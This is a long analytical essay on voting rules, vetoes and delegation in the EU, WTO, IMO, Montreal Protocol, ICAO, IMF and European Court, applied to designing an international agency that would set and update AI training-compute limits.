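Häge and Toshkov counted the directives proposed in each half-year from 1976 to 2003 and identified the pivotal government, the one whose votes were needed to pass a more integrationist law. In late 1984, for example, such a law needed 45 of the Council's 63 votes. Ireland, Greece and Denmark were the least favourable to integration, but together they had only 11 votes, too few to block it. With Britain's 10 votes they could have blocked it, so Britain was pivotal. Each additional point of support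 for integration in the pivotal government's manifestos was associated with about 14 per cent more proposals, with a margin of error from 4 to 25 per cent. The effect was stronger for amendments to existing laws than for new laws.

In *Institutional constraints, legislative activism and policy change*, Citi finds a similar pattern in eight policy sectors between 1984 and 2012. The Commission proposed more when there was less gridlock, and more proposals led to more reform. Decisions can therefore be fast even when deadlock is serious. If an AI agency's secretariat expected the United States to veto a tighter training limit, it might never propose one, and the agency's records would show no delay.

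The number of laws adopted is a partial check on whether enlargement slowed decisions. According to Toshkov, the Council, alone or with the Parliament, adopted 276 directives in the five years before mid-2004, 220 in the next five and 206 in the five after that. Regulations rose slightly, from 827 to 854 and then 876. Output did not collapse, but nobody knows how many laws the Union needed. Hertz and Leuffen, in *Group Size and Formalization*, report initial evidence that decisions after the eastern enlargement stayed closer to the status quo, which a count of laws would not show.

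### Two, five or thirty veto holders

Delay would harm an AI agency more than it harms most legislators. The median Commission proposal from the mid-1980s waited about 110 days, usually under majority rule. If an agency took that long under majority voting, Schulz and König's ratio implies it would take about 530 days under unanimity. At Ho's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, a fixed training limit would become twice as loose in 110 days and about 28 times as loose in 530.

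Majority voting would not speed up decisions in MIRI's two-member Council. Their speed would depend mainly on how far apart the preferences of the United States and China are, which is the factor researchers have measured least well.

A council of five has more options. Suppose its members stand at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on the scale of strictness. Under unanimity, the core runs from 2 to 8. The council could instead require four votes out of five, including those of the United States and China. This would shrink the core to 4–6 if those two countries are at 4 and 6, but leave it at 2–8 if they are at 2 and 8.

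For an agency with thirty members, the Union's experience supports qualified majority voting but offers little reassurance about giving every member a veto. The Union still requires unanimity for most foreign policy decisions and for admitting new members. Even where the treaty allows a majority vote on foreign policy, a government can stop it by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy". In 2025 Hungary used its veto to hold up accession talks with Ukraine.

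Governments sometimes find a way around a veto. The Union's freeze on Russian central bank assets used to expire every six months unless every member agreed to renew it. In December 2025 the Council used an emergency economic clause to make the freeze indefinite by qualified majority, over the opposition of Hungary and Slovakia. A single member could no longer end the freeze by refusing to renew it, but the Council could make this change only because the treaties already contained a clause that allowed a majority vote.

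An AI agency would also lack much of what makes majority voting tolerable to governments in the Union. The Union can use its budget to compensate governments that are outvoted. Its governments also negotiate hundreds of laws at once, so they have far more chances to return favours than they would in an agency that decided only a few rules a year.

The Union's courts can order a government to obey a law it voted against and can fine it for refusing. They can also adapt old laws through interpretation while the Council is deadlocked. An international AI agency could not rely on courts for enforcement in the same way, because no court could make the United States or China shut down a data centre.

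## Rule changes in the WTO and in technical treaty bodies

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and, unlike the European Union, never outvotes any of them. Its charter allows votes on most matters, but members have held only one. According to *On the Rocks* (Wolfe and Ungphakorn, 2025), that vote admitted Ecuador in 1995, after members misread the rules, and they have decided everything by consensus since. Governments have to defend trade rules at home, and parliaments are less likely to pass a law imposed by other countries. Some other global bodies change their technical rules without every member's agreement.

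### Nine rounds of trade talks

Members of the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), have negotiated in long rounds. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose 2012) lists the number of participating countries and the length of each round. A summary of the work on the policy site VoxEU also gives the tariff cuts.

| Round | Began | Participants | Length in months | Average tariff cut |
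|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 | 3% |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 | 4% |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 | 3% |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 | 4% |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 | 37% |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 | 33% |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 | 38% |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | Never concluded | None agreed |

*Tariff cuts are for industrial products. Those for the first five rounds are American cuts only.*

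Moser and Rose write that trade rounds grew longer "consistently with the number of participants", but the relationship is loose. Torquay had 38 participants and took 7 months, while the next two rounds had 26 each and took 16 and 22 months. A round's date predicts its length better, since every round after Annecy lasted longer than the one before. So anything else that grew over those decades could explain the delay just as well as membership.

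The broader agenda may well explain why later rounds took longer. Early rounds dealt mainly with tariffs, whereas the Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that trade agreements with more provisions beyond the usual ones take significantly longer to negotiate and ratify. The later rounds also achieved more. The Uruguay Round cut tariffs by about 5 per cent for each year of talks, compared with about 2 per cent at Geneva II. Long rounds may themselves increase the number of participants, because more countries have time to join. The number of participants also overstates the number of real veto players, since GATT long excused developing countries from matching the cuts that rich ones made.

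### Regional agreements

Eight completed rounds are too few to separate these explanations, so Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. These took 28 months on average to negotiate. In their model, doubling the number of partners multiplies the chance of concluding a deal in any short interval by

2<sup>−0.642</sup> ≈ 0.64

which is a fall of 36 per cent. The chance halves if the partners come from more than one region of the world. Talks between richer countries and between those more open to trade ended sooner, but a wide income gap between the partners had no measurable effect.

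This supports the prediction about the number of veto players better than the one about the distance between them, because neither region nor income shows what trade rules a government wants. Even the effect of the number of partners is less certain than Moser and Rose suggest, since it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled jointly for the involvement of the United States, the European Union and existing trade blocs. Part of the effect may be a difference between talks with two partners and talks with more. When they replaced the number of partners with an indicator for two-party talks, such talks were nearly three times as likely to conclude at any given moment. That would fit the earlier calculation that the first members added to a small council are the most likely to make its rules harder to change.

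The sample also includes only agreements that governments signed. It therefore omits the talks on a free trade area for 34 countries in the Americas, which broke down in 2005. If large negotiations fail more often than small ones, the study understates how much the number of countries matters.

### One objection to an investment agreement

WTO members that cannot persuade everyone can negotiate a plurilateral agreement, which binds only those that join. But adding one to WTO rules requires a decision "exclusively by consensus", so members' unused right to vote does not apply.

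The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement has 131 participants, or 79 per cent of WTO members. They have asked 12 times, without success, to add it to the WTO's rules, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal explain in St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* that the agreement simplifies procedures and makes rules for investors more transparent. It is modest in scope and does not open markets, protect investments or let investors sue governments.

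Reuters' *WTO reform prospects clouded by investment deal block, sources say* reports that India, South Africa and Türkiye blocked the agreement at one earlier meeting. South Africa then withdrew its objection, and Türkiye's minister lifted his country's at the opening of the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, leaving India as the only one of the three still objecting. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that Mozambique, speaking for the African members, pleaded with India to give way because the agreement might bring investment to the continent. India refused on 28 March, and its commerce minister, Goyal (2026), praised the country's "courage to stand alone".

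India argues that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate and that plurilateral agreements, which only some members join, undermine a system meant for all. It also wants members to agree on safeguards for such agreements before adding any. Mehta (2026) objects in *India's WTO Paradox* that India's resistance conflicts with its domestic reforms.

The spatial model explains India's veto better if the issue is how the WTO makes rules than if it is only investment, because the investment agreement would not bind India. Once members had added one plurilateral agreement, they could add others on subjects that India cared about more, and India would have less bargaining power in talks among the whole membership. As in Dziuda and Loeper's model, a state can reject a change because of what might follow, even if the change itself would do it little harm now.

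India may be softening its position. In September 2026 it circulated principles for the safeguards it wants, shortly after a summit at which it and the other BRICS countries called for ways to bring plurilateral agreements into the WTO. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether the shift is serious. India is also not alone in wanting to keep the veto. In October the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific members circulated a paper mainly about limiting the damage plurilateral agreements might do, although 40 of its 64 members had joined the investment agreement.

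### Applying a blocked agreement anyway

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which among other things bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties, has 67 participants. India has also led the opposition to adding this agreement to the WTO's rules, sometimes with a few supporters. Under a two-thirds rule like WAICO's, 111 votes would be enough if all 166 members voted. The investment agreement's participants could reach that number by themselves, but the e-commerce agreement's participants would need another 44 votes. The consensus rule therefore fully explains only the failure to add the investment agreement.

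At Yaoundé, the e-commerce group announced that it would apply its agreement without waiting for the other WTO members. Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target date. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that India and Pakistan questioned the plan in the WTO's General Council in July, and that the United States and Brazil joined them. Pakistan objected to the group's use of the WTO's director-general and staff without consensus among members, not to the agreement's content. The European Union replied, in EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), that the WTO's charter does not prevent members from applying an agreement before they add it to the rules. In October the United States and the European Union were still arguing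 over whether the director-general could hold the ratification documents.

Both agreements thus remain outside the WTO's rules. Members had also repeatedly renewed a temporary ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions since 1998, but the ministers let it lapse. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* describes how the United States pressed for a permanent ban, several developing countries refused, and a compromise of four to six years failed. Members had made a WTO reform plan conditional on a deal about duties, so they could not adopt that plan either.

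A group of willing states can get much of what it wants from an e-commerce agreement without India. But if 67 states adopted a strict limit on AI training and the United States or China did not, the most dangerous training runs could continue.

Gu (2025), in *Remodel the World Trade Organization*, denies that consensus is the WTO's real problem. The World Bank's board also decides by consensus, but it has only 25 members, and Gu proposes a WTO board of about 20. The comparison supports the idea that numbers matter, but it leaves out that World Bank directors cast weighted votes if they cannot agree, so a lone objector knows they can be outvoted. The WTO would also need consensus to create such a board.

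### Rules that change unless states object

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, once had trouble changing its safety rules even though no state vetoed the changes. Under its 1960 safety convention, two-thirds of the parties had to ratify each amendment before it took effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough ratifications because most governments had not got round to ratifying them.

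Under the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), amendments to technical rules no longer need active acceptance. They take effect after a fixed period unless enough parties object, a procedure called tacit acceptance. States that object in time are exempt from the amendment. Changes to the convention's main articles still require active acceptance.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, goes further. Its parties can adjust the phase-out schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state can choose whether to ratify.

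At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a Council of 36 states adopts technical standards for all 193 members. A majority of the members can reject a standard, and any state that finds one impracticable can notify ICAO that its own rules differ.

| | IMO safety rules | Montreal Protocol adjustments | ICAO annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of parties voting | Two-thirds of parties voting, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Two-thirds of the Council |
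| Time limit | One to two years for objections, then six months | Six months after notification | At least three months |
| What stops an adopted change | Objections from over a third of parties, or from parties with half the world's merchant tonnage | Nothing | Disapproval by a majority of members |
| Opt-out | Object before the deadline | None, except leaving the treaty | Notify a difference |
| Example | Security code for ships and ports | Faster phase-out of HCFCs, used in refrigeration | Rules for measuring and offsetting airline emissions |
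| Adopted | 12 December 2002 | September 2007 | 27 June 2018 |
| In force | 1 July 2004 | 14 May 2008 | Applied from 1 January 2019 |

### Changing a computing threshold this way

Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed training limit would become about 36 times looser in the time the IMO's security code took to come into force after adoption, about four times looser in the Montreal Protocol's waiting period, and about three times looser in ICAO's. These periods exclude the negotiations before adoption. An AI agency that copied the IMO would have to set each new limit for the technology expected 18 months later.

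The Montreal Protocol's division between adjustments and amendments suits AI rules well. Lowering a limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP resembles speeding up the phase-out of a listed chemical, while restricting a new kind of research resembles adding a chemical to the list. Amendments can take much longer than adjustments. The parties agreed in October 2016 to add HFCs, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, but the United States ratified that amendment only in 2022.

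Opt-outs would work much less well for a training limit. A country that rejects a safety standard for ships or aircraft still has a reason to comply, because it needs foreign ports and airports to admit its ships and aircraft. A training run takes place at home and needs no such admission. If the United States opted out of a lower limit, American companies could train larger models than anyone else, and China would have little reason to accept the limit for itself.

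MIRI's draft uses a kind of tacit acceptance for changes made by its technical body. One objection from the United States or China cancels a change for everyone, whereas at the IMO a state that objects usually exempts only itself. An AI treaty could protect powerful states without naming them by using a test like the IMO's tonnage test. If states with half the world's AI computing power could block a change, the United States could probably do so alone, but China could not and might refuse to join for that reason.

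### The voting rule or low disagreement

The IMO's change of procedure is the best evidence that the rule itself matters. The subject and most of the states stayed the same, yet amendments that had stalled for years began to come into force on schedule. The new rule, tacit acceptance, overcame inaction, but this case does not show that it can overcome determined opposition.

A dispute at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) suggests that a powerful state can delay a rule change even without a veto. In April 2025, an IMO committee voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions. The plan still needed a two-thirds vote that October, after which tacit acceptance would have applied. The United States, which had no veto, threatened the plan's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for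 a year.

The Montreal Protocol's parties and ICAO had also reduced disagreement before they acted. Parties to the Montreal Protocol have always adopted adjustments by consensus, although they could have voted. Companies had developed substitutes for many of the chemicals, and a fund paid developing countries' costs. The parties did disagree over HFCs, and took seven years from the first proposals to reach a deal. ICAO's emissions rules applied within about six months of adoption, but participation in the offsetting scheme was voluntary until the end of 2026.

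States probably accept fast procedures where they expect to lose little, as Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning implies, so the technical bodies would have a good record even if their procedures added nothing. India's veto at Yaoundé, however, suggests that procedures do matter. Nearly every member was willing to add the investment agreement, and it would have passed under a two-thirds rule. Changing the voting rule can therefore help when one state's objection, or simple inaction, holds up something that most states want. If the United States and China disagreed about a training limit, outvoting one of them would change the text, but that state could still ignore the limit, leave the agency, or put pressure on the states that had voted for it.

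## Whether deadlock frees secretariats and courts

When members cannot agree on a new rule, the old one stays in force, and the secretariat and courts still have to apply it. A secretariat may decide whether two linked training runs count as one, and a court may decide which research a ban covers. Either can change a rule's effect without changing its text. If all members must agree to reverse such a decision, any one of them can block the reversal, just as it can block a new rule.

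### When the official moves first

Tsebelis and Garrett (2001) model this idea in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*. A bureaucracy or court first chooses how to apply existing law. The members then either accept the result or replace it under their usual voting rule. The model assumes that the members know what everyone wants and can easily observe what the bureaucracy or court does. It also assumes that the bureaucracy or court would rather not provoke a reversal, which would damage its reputation for impartiality.

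With two states at 2 and 8 on the scale of strictness, any decision from 2 to 8 survives because the states cannot agree on a replacement. This range is their unanimity core. An official can choose any rule within it, but one who wants 10 must stop at 8, because both states would agree to replace anything stricter. The rule previously in force does not limit this choice. If it was 5, a secretariat whose decisions stand until both states reverse them can move it to 7, while one that can only propose changes could not move it. If the states move to 4 and 6, the official can choose only from 4 to 6.

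Tsebelis and Garrett model seven governments with ideal points from 1 to 7 on a scale of European integration. They follow the common assumption that the Commission and the European Court of Justice want more integration than any government.

| Governments needed to overturn a decision | Results that survive | What the Commission or Court chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| Five | 3 to 5 | 5 |
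| Four | 4 only | 4 |

*Where the result is an end point, the actual choice may lie just inside it.*

Under WAICO's two-thirds rule, a secretariat with the same powers could choose anything between the positions of the thirteenth and twenty-sixth of its 38 members.

The model also offers an explanation of European history. Before 1987, governments seldom outvoted one another and could amend the founding treaty only unanimously, so the Court could interpret it boldly. The Commission had similar freedom in theory but little chance to use it, because a deadlocked Council passed few laws for it to implement. Majority voting then produced many more laws but gave the Commission and the Court less freedom in applying each one. Their freedom grew again when the European Parliament gained an equal say, because it and the Council could then block each other. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler had already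 observed that the Court was most active when governments legislated least. The fit with history is encouraging but is a weak test, because Tsebelis and Garrett knew this history when they built the model.

The Commission's experience before 1987 matters for AI because deadlock helps only an official who already has rules to apply. A treaty that bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would leave a secretariat little to interpret, while one that bans "dangerous" training would let it set almost any limit.

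### Limits on the model

Members can restrict an official in advance. In the European Union, committees of national representatives review some of the Commission's decisions on how to implement laws. Some committees only advise, while others can refer a decision to the Council. According to Tsebelis and Garrett, about 80 per cent of legislation between 1987 and 1995 involved no such committee, and about 40 per cent of the remainder involved one that only gave advice, which leaves roughly 12 per cent with a stronger check. They argue that governments find it harder to agree on restrictions unanimously than by majority.

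Members may also refuse to make a rule if an official could apply it in a way they did not intend. Suppose the current rule is 1 and the two states would both prefer 2.5. If a secretariat that wants 8 could apply the new rule as 8, the lenient state would end up 6 points from its ideal instead of 1 point, so it would veto the rule. Tsebelis and Garrett consider this strategy extreme, because laws often exist already and usually outlast the officials who apply them. This objection is less convincing for a new AI agency, which would start without laws and whose first officials might make the most important decisions.

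Other scholars doubt that a court's power comes mainly from the distance between governments. Stone Sweet and Sandholtz, in *A Comment on Tsebelis and Garrett*, complain that the original article provides "something much more limited" than the unified model promised. Their approach is close to neofunctionalism, a theory in which cross-border trade creates demand for common rules. European institutions supply those rules, which lead to new disputes and then to further rules, and governments gradually lose control. On this account, a court needs a steady flow of cases from companies and citizens. An AI agency that dealt mainly with two governments might have very few cases, however far apart the governments were.

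### Disagreement at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. Its staff negotiate the loans, and an Executive Board representing the member states approves them, usually by consensus. In *Master or Servant?* (2010), the political scientist Mark Copelovitch examined whether disagreement among the largest shareholders gives the staff more freedom. He studied 197 loans on ordinary terms to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003. He treated the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom as jointly in charge of the staff, and measured their interest in rescuing a borrowing country by how much money their banks had at stake there.

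Copelovitch found that differences among the five governments helped explain the size of loans and their conditions. But these differences gave the staff more freedom only in some circumstances. In others, the governments fought over the loan or traded support, with one backing another's favoured borrower in return for the same help later.

This mixed result makes sense because the IMF's procedure differs from the model's. The Board has to approve a loan before the borrower gets any money, so a deadlock would stop the staff's plan instead of protecting it. Staff can therefore exploit disagreement only by choosing among loans the Board would accept. An AI secretariat that needed the Council's approval for every new threshold would be in much the same position.

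### Threats to the European Court of Justice

The European Court of Justice comes closer to the model because its rulings take effect without anybody's approval. Governments can together override a ruling by changing the law or the treaty, and the government that lost the case can refuse to comply. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, tested whether these threats influence the judges.

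Governments may send the Court written observations even on cases they are not involved in, and researchers can tell from these observations which side a government favours. Carrubba and colleagues compared the observations with the Court's rulings from 1987 to 1997, giving more weight to governments with more votes in the Council. They concluded that governments' preferences had a "systematic and substantively important impact" on the rulings.

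A written observation contains legal arguments as well as a political signal, so its influence is hard to interpret. If five governments support a company and the company wins, the judges may have feared the governments or may have found their arguments convincing. Researchers try to separate these explanations by using the opinion of the Advocate General, an independent adviser who recommends a ruling to the Court. But that opinion is only a rough measure of which side has the better legal case.

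In *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override* (2012), Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the same data and rejected the conclusion. They argued that the threat of override was not credible, which the voting rules make plausible. In the Union of 15 members, a qualified majority needed 62 of the Council's 87 votes, and France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten each. Even if all four disliked a ruling, they would have been 22 votes short of changing an ordinary law, and a treaty change needed all 15 governments.

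Stone Sweet and Brunell also found that non-compliance tended to lead to litigation by giving others a reason to sue. They added that even governments that acted against the Court's rulings failed to restrain it. A dispute over pensions illustrates their point. In the *Barber* case of 1990, the Court required equal treatment of men and women in occupational pensions. Governments feared large claims for past years and agreed unanimously, in a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty, to limit the ruling to pensions earned after its date. The Court accepted the limit, but in 1994 it held that the protocol did not cover workers whom a pension scheme had excluded altogether, so they could claim for earlier years.

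Stone Sweet and Brunell declared that neofunctionalism had won "in a landslide". Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla replied in *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration* (2012) that they could not find support for this in the data and that their critics had misjudged their theory.

The rarity of overrides cannot settle the dispute, because governments will seldom override a court whether or not they can threaten it. A court that fears them will avoid rulings that they would unite to overturn. Researchers therefore have to look at how rulings vary with what governments want.

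*Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (Larsson and Naurin 2016) does this without assuming that judges know exactly how governments will react. Suppose a court wants 9, the lenient state is at 2, and the court thinks the strict state is equally likely to be at 6 or 8. A ruling of 6 is safe and leaves the court 3 points from its ideal. A ruling of 8 survives if the strict state is at 8, but if that state is at 6, the two states will replace the ruling, perhaps with 5. In that case, ruling 8 leaves the court 2.5 points from its ideal on average, so the court will rule 8 unless it counts the embarrassment of an override as a loss of more than 1 point. A written observation that reveals the strict state's position removes this uncertainty.

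Larsson and Naurin found a strong correlation between the Court's rulings and the signals it received from governments. The legal merits did not fully explain this correlation, and it fitted the theory that judges try to avoid being overridden. But Larsson and Naurin describe override as a fairly imprecise way to control a court, because judges can misread the risk and rule too timidly or too boldly.

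Larsson argues in *Minoritarian Activism* (2016) that the Court can defy a majority of governments as long as a minority supports it, which makes it neither a runaway agent nor an obedient servant. The risk of political attacks on the Court rises as governments unite, and he argues that such attacks have happened. The Court also tries to prevent them by citing its earlier judgments to persuade reluctant governments. Similarly, *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* finds that national courts in democracies are more independent in practice where seats in the legislature are divided among more parties.

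These studies make it likely that disagreement among governments gives a court some room to act, but they do not show that the court can use the whole core. A government's written observation shows which side it is on, but not how far the ruling is from its ideal point, so researchers cannot tell whether a court stopped at 6 or went as far as 8.

### Who may strike down a technical decision

An AI treaty could let a technical body set the training limit and allow the Council to reverse its decision only by consensus. Deadlock between the United States and China would then leave the body's decision in place. MIRI's draft instead lets either country alone strike down a change made by the Coalition Technical Body, so deadlock would preserve the previous rule.

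Suppose the technical body wants 7 and the states are still at 2 and 8.

| Rule in force | Result if only both states together can overturn a change | Result if either state can strike it down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 |

*A result of 4 means a rule just below 4, which the lenient state slightly prefers to 0.*

When either state can strike down a change, the body can make only changes that both states prefer to the existing rule. It can act quickly when the rule is 10, but then the two states could have agreed on a change themselves. The thirty-day emergency rule gives the head of the body somewhat more freedom, but only briefly.

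The individual veto fits the draft treaty's aims. Scher and colleagues expect little trust between the parties and say that the treaty must accommodate the strategic interests of both powers. The draft supports separate American and Chinese verification, so that neither country has to rely on the other or on a neutral body. A government that insists on checking its rival's data centres itself is unlikely to let international officials tighten its own limits without its consent.

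The body might still gain some freedom because a veto takes effort and attracts attention. Suppose the lenient state would accept a rule up to half a point further from its ideal to avoid using its veto. The body could then raise the rule from 5 to 5.5 without being vetoed. If the state judged each step separately, six steps would take the rule to 8. A state that foresaw this pattern would veto the first step, and governments would probably watch a training limit closely. They might be less careful about the dozens of definitions that determine how inspectors count chips or add up a run's computation.

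A treaty could combine the two arrangements by giving the body a fixed range. For example, the body could set any limit with an effect between 4 and 6, and the Council could reverse its choice only by consensus. A body that wanted 7 would choose 6, which is only one point stricter than a rule of 5. If drift had weakened the limit to 3, the body could raise it to at least 4 without asking either state. The states would still have to agree on the range, but they could do so once, before they knew which decisions the body would make.

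### Appointments, money and refusal

Even if a consensus rule protects an official's decisions, one state may be able to control the official in other ways. The WTO Appellate Body's rulings on trade disputes were almost impossible to override, because they took effect unless every WTO member, including the country that had just won, agreed to reject them. The United States complained that the judges had created obligations that members never accepted. It could not block their rulings, so it blocked new appointments, which also required consensus. By December 2019, the Appellate Body had too few judges left to hear new appeals.

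MIRI's Council also has to agree on the head of the technical body. If a single state could not veto that person's decisions, the two states would disagree over the appointment instead. Suppose the rule is 5, it stays at 5 while the post is vacant, and a new head will change it to whatever level he or she prefers. The lenient state would accept only a candidate who wants 5 or less, and the strict state only one who wants 5 or more, so they could agree only on a candidate who wants exactly 5. The treaty could keep the old head in office until the states choose a successor, but then the state that preferred the old head could block every replacement.

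European governments face less risk of such a stalemate because they fill many posts at regular intervals and have long experience of sharing them out. Tsebelis and Garrett note that these governments appoint commissioners and judges for renewable terms but cannot dismiss them over decisions they dislike. Tsebelis and Garrett doubt that the prospect of reappointment constrains these officials much.

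A large contributor can also put pressure on a secretariat by threatening to withhold money. José Bustani was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors verify the destruction of chemical arms. In 2002 the United States, which paid about 22 per cent of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its contributions. Bustani said that Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, two years after re-electing him unanimously. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

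The model assumes that members can easily see what officials do, but officials also need information from members. A secretariat could not set a sensible limit if the United States and China withheld data about their companies' AI models.

Finally, a state can ignore a decision or leave. Tsebelis and Garrett mention research by Bernadette Kilroy suggesting that the European Court considered this risk, as it tended not to rule against certain coalitions of governments. In the example, suppose the lenient state would ignore any limit stricter than 6. A technical body that wanted 7 would have to settle for 6 if it cared about the limit's actual effect, although the formal rules would let it choose anything up to 8. For the United States and China, non-compliance works much like an individual veto that no treaty can remove. But a state would lose more by not complying than by using a formal veto,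 because the other state would probably stop complying too.

### What to leave to experts

Autonomy would help most with speed. At Ho's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, the training limit would become up to ten times looser than intended if the Council reset it once a year, but only up to about 1.2 times looser if a technical body reset it every month. Specialists would also be better than diplomats at judging how much a new training method had changed the computation needed.

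But no one can determine from expertise alone how much risk to accept in exchange for useful AI. If the lenient state wants 2 and the strict state wants 8, an official who chooses 7 is making a political decision, even if that official is a scientist. Citizens cannot vote the official out, and their governments can reverse the decision only if both agree. A mistake would be just as hard to correct if one state benefited from it.

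Such an official would also struggle to appear neutral to both states, and using the full width of the core could destroy the trust that the job requires. Larsson's account of the European Court implies that an independent institution needs allies. On a council of two, a limit of 7 survives because the strict state refuses to give it up. The lenient state may therefore see the secretariat as a tool of its rival and cut the secretariat's funds, withhold data or prepare to leave.

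This favours giving the technical body only the narrow task of recalculating the FLOP threshold as algorithms improve. Consensus could protect that calculation from a single veto, while the Council would still decide how capable a permitted model may be. Even this task would give the body considerable power, because moving from one end of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress to the other would change the next year's limit by a factor of 25.

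## Whether vetoes bring powerful states in

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over almost every decision because its drafters expect them to stay out otherwise. These vetoes would slow changes to the agency's rules, a delay that is unavoidable if the drafters are right but unnecessary if both countries would join on weaker terms.

### What a veto is worth to its holder

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), the legal scholars Posner and Sykes find every existing system unsatisfactory because it is hard to design one that both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. According to Forethought's summary, they start from the same trade-off as Buchanan and Tullock, and call an outvoted state's losses exploitation costs. They add that the best rule depends on how differently decisions affect members and how much members value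 the future. Similar states should accept weaker voting rules, since a majority would rarely want something that badly hurts the rest. So should patient states, presumably because later decisions can make up for a lost vote.

A veto protects a state from exploitation, but it loses value as other states get one too. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of liking any proposal, gains 3 if a proposal it likes passes, and loses 5 if one it dislikes passes. If every proposal passes, it gains 0.6 per proposal on average. If it alone has a veto, it gains 2.1. If *n* states have vetoes and their views are independent, its average gain is

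3 × 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 1.5 with two veto holders, 1.0 with three and 0.5 with five. With five it would do better if nobody had a veto. A state that could get 0.9 by staying outside would join a council of two or three veto holders, but not one of four. Vetoes can therefore attract members only while few states have them, unless the members' views are closely aligned.

### When only unanimity enforces itself

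A second argument for vetoes concerns compliance. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003) models an organisation that cannot force its members to comply. Members vote on a joint action that works only if all of them take part, as might be true of a limit on AI training. Each member gets a benefit *B* if the action succeeds, and incurs a loss that is either low (below *B*) or high (above *B*), but only that member knows which.

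If the members meet once, a state with a high cost will not act, whatever the vote. The best they can do is to act when everybody is in favour. If they meet repeatedly, an outvoted state may comply to keep the organisation going. It does so when

*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *B* ≤ [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × *U*

where *θ*<sub>H</sub> is the high cost, *δ* the weight of the next round relative to the present one, and *U* a member's average gain per round under the voting rule. The left side is what the state saves by defecting now, and the right side is what it loses if cooperation ends.

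In a three-state example, each state gets a benefit of 1 and faces a cost of either 0.4 or 1.8. When two are in favour, they gain 0.6 each and the third loses 0.8, so majority rule is best for the group as a whole. If each state is independently as likely to be for as against, *U* is 0.125. Majority rule then survives only if *δ* is at least 0.86, and below that the states need unanimity. Requiring a larger majority does not help, because any outvoted state still saves 0.8 by defecting.

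Similar preferences make majority rule easier to sustain. If the three states all agree 60 per cent of the time instead of 25, *U* rises to 0.21 and a *δ* of 0.8 is enough. Maggi and Morelli also find that payments between members help, and that majority rule is easier to sustain in organisations that decide often, since a defector forfeits more decisions. An AI agency that revised its rules every few months would have this advantage, unless a government expected that a short breakaway could win the AI race for good. The threat of ending later cooperation would then do little to deter it.

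The model assumes that states choose the voting rule before they know which side of future disputes they will be on, but the United States and China would already know a good deal about which side they would take. Maggi and Morelli suggest, without working it out, that when some members have less to lose from a break-up, the best arrangement may give vetoes only to those members. A later model, in Caro-Burnett's *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (2022), allows for unequal voting weights when members differ.

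### The option of acting alone

Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) considers what happens to a veto when another power can act without the organisation. If the lenient state prefers a rule of 2 and the strict state a rule of 8, an existing rule of 5 is in the unanimity core, because one of them would veto any change. But suppose the strict state could achieve the effect of a 7 by itself, perhaps by cutting off chip supplies, at a cost to itself equal to 1.5 points. Acting alone would then be as good for it as an agreed rule of 5.5. The lenient state would prefer any agreed rule below 7 to having a 7 imposed from outside, so the two can agree to replace 5 with a rule between 5.5 and 7.

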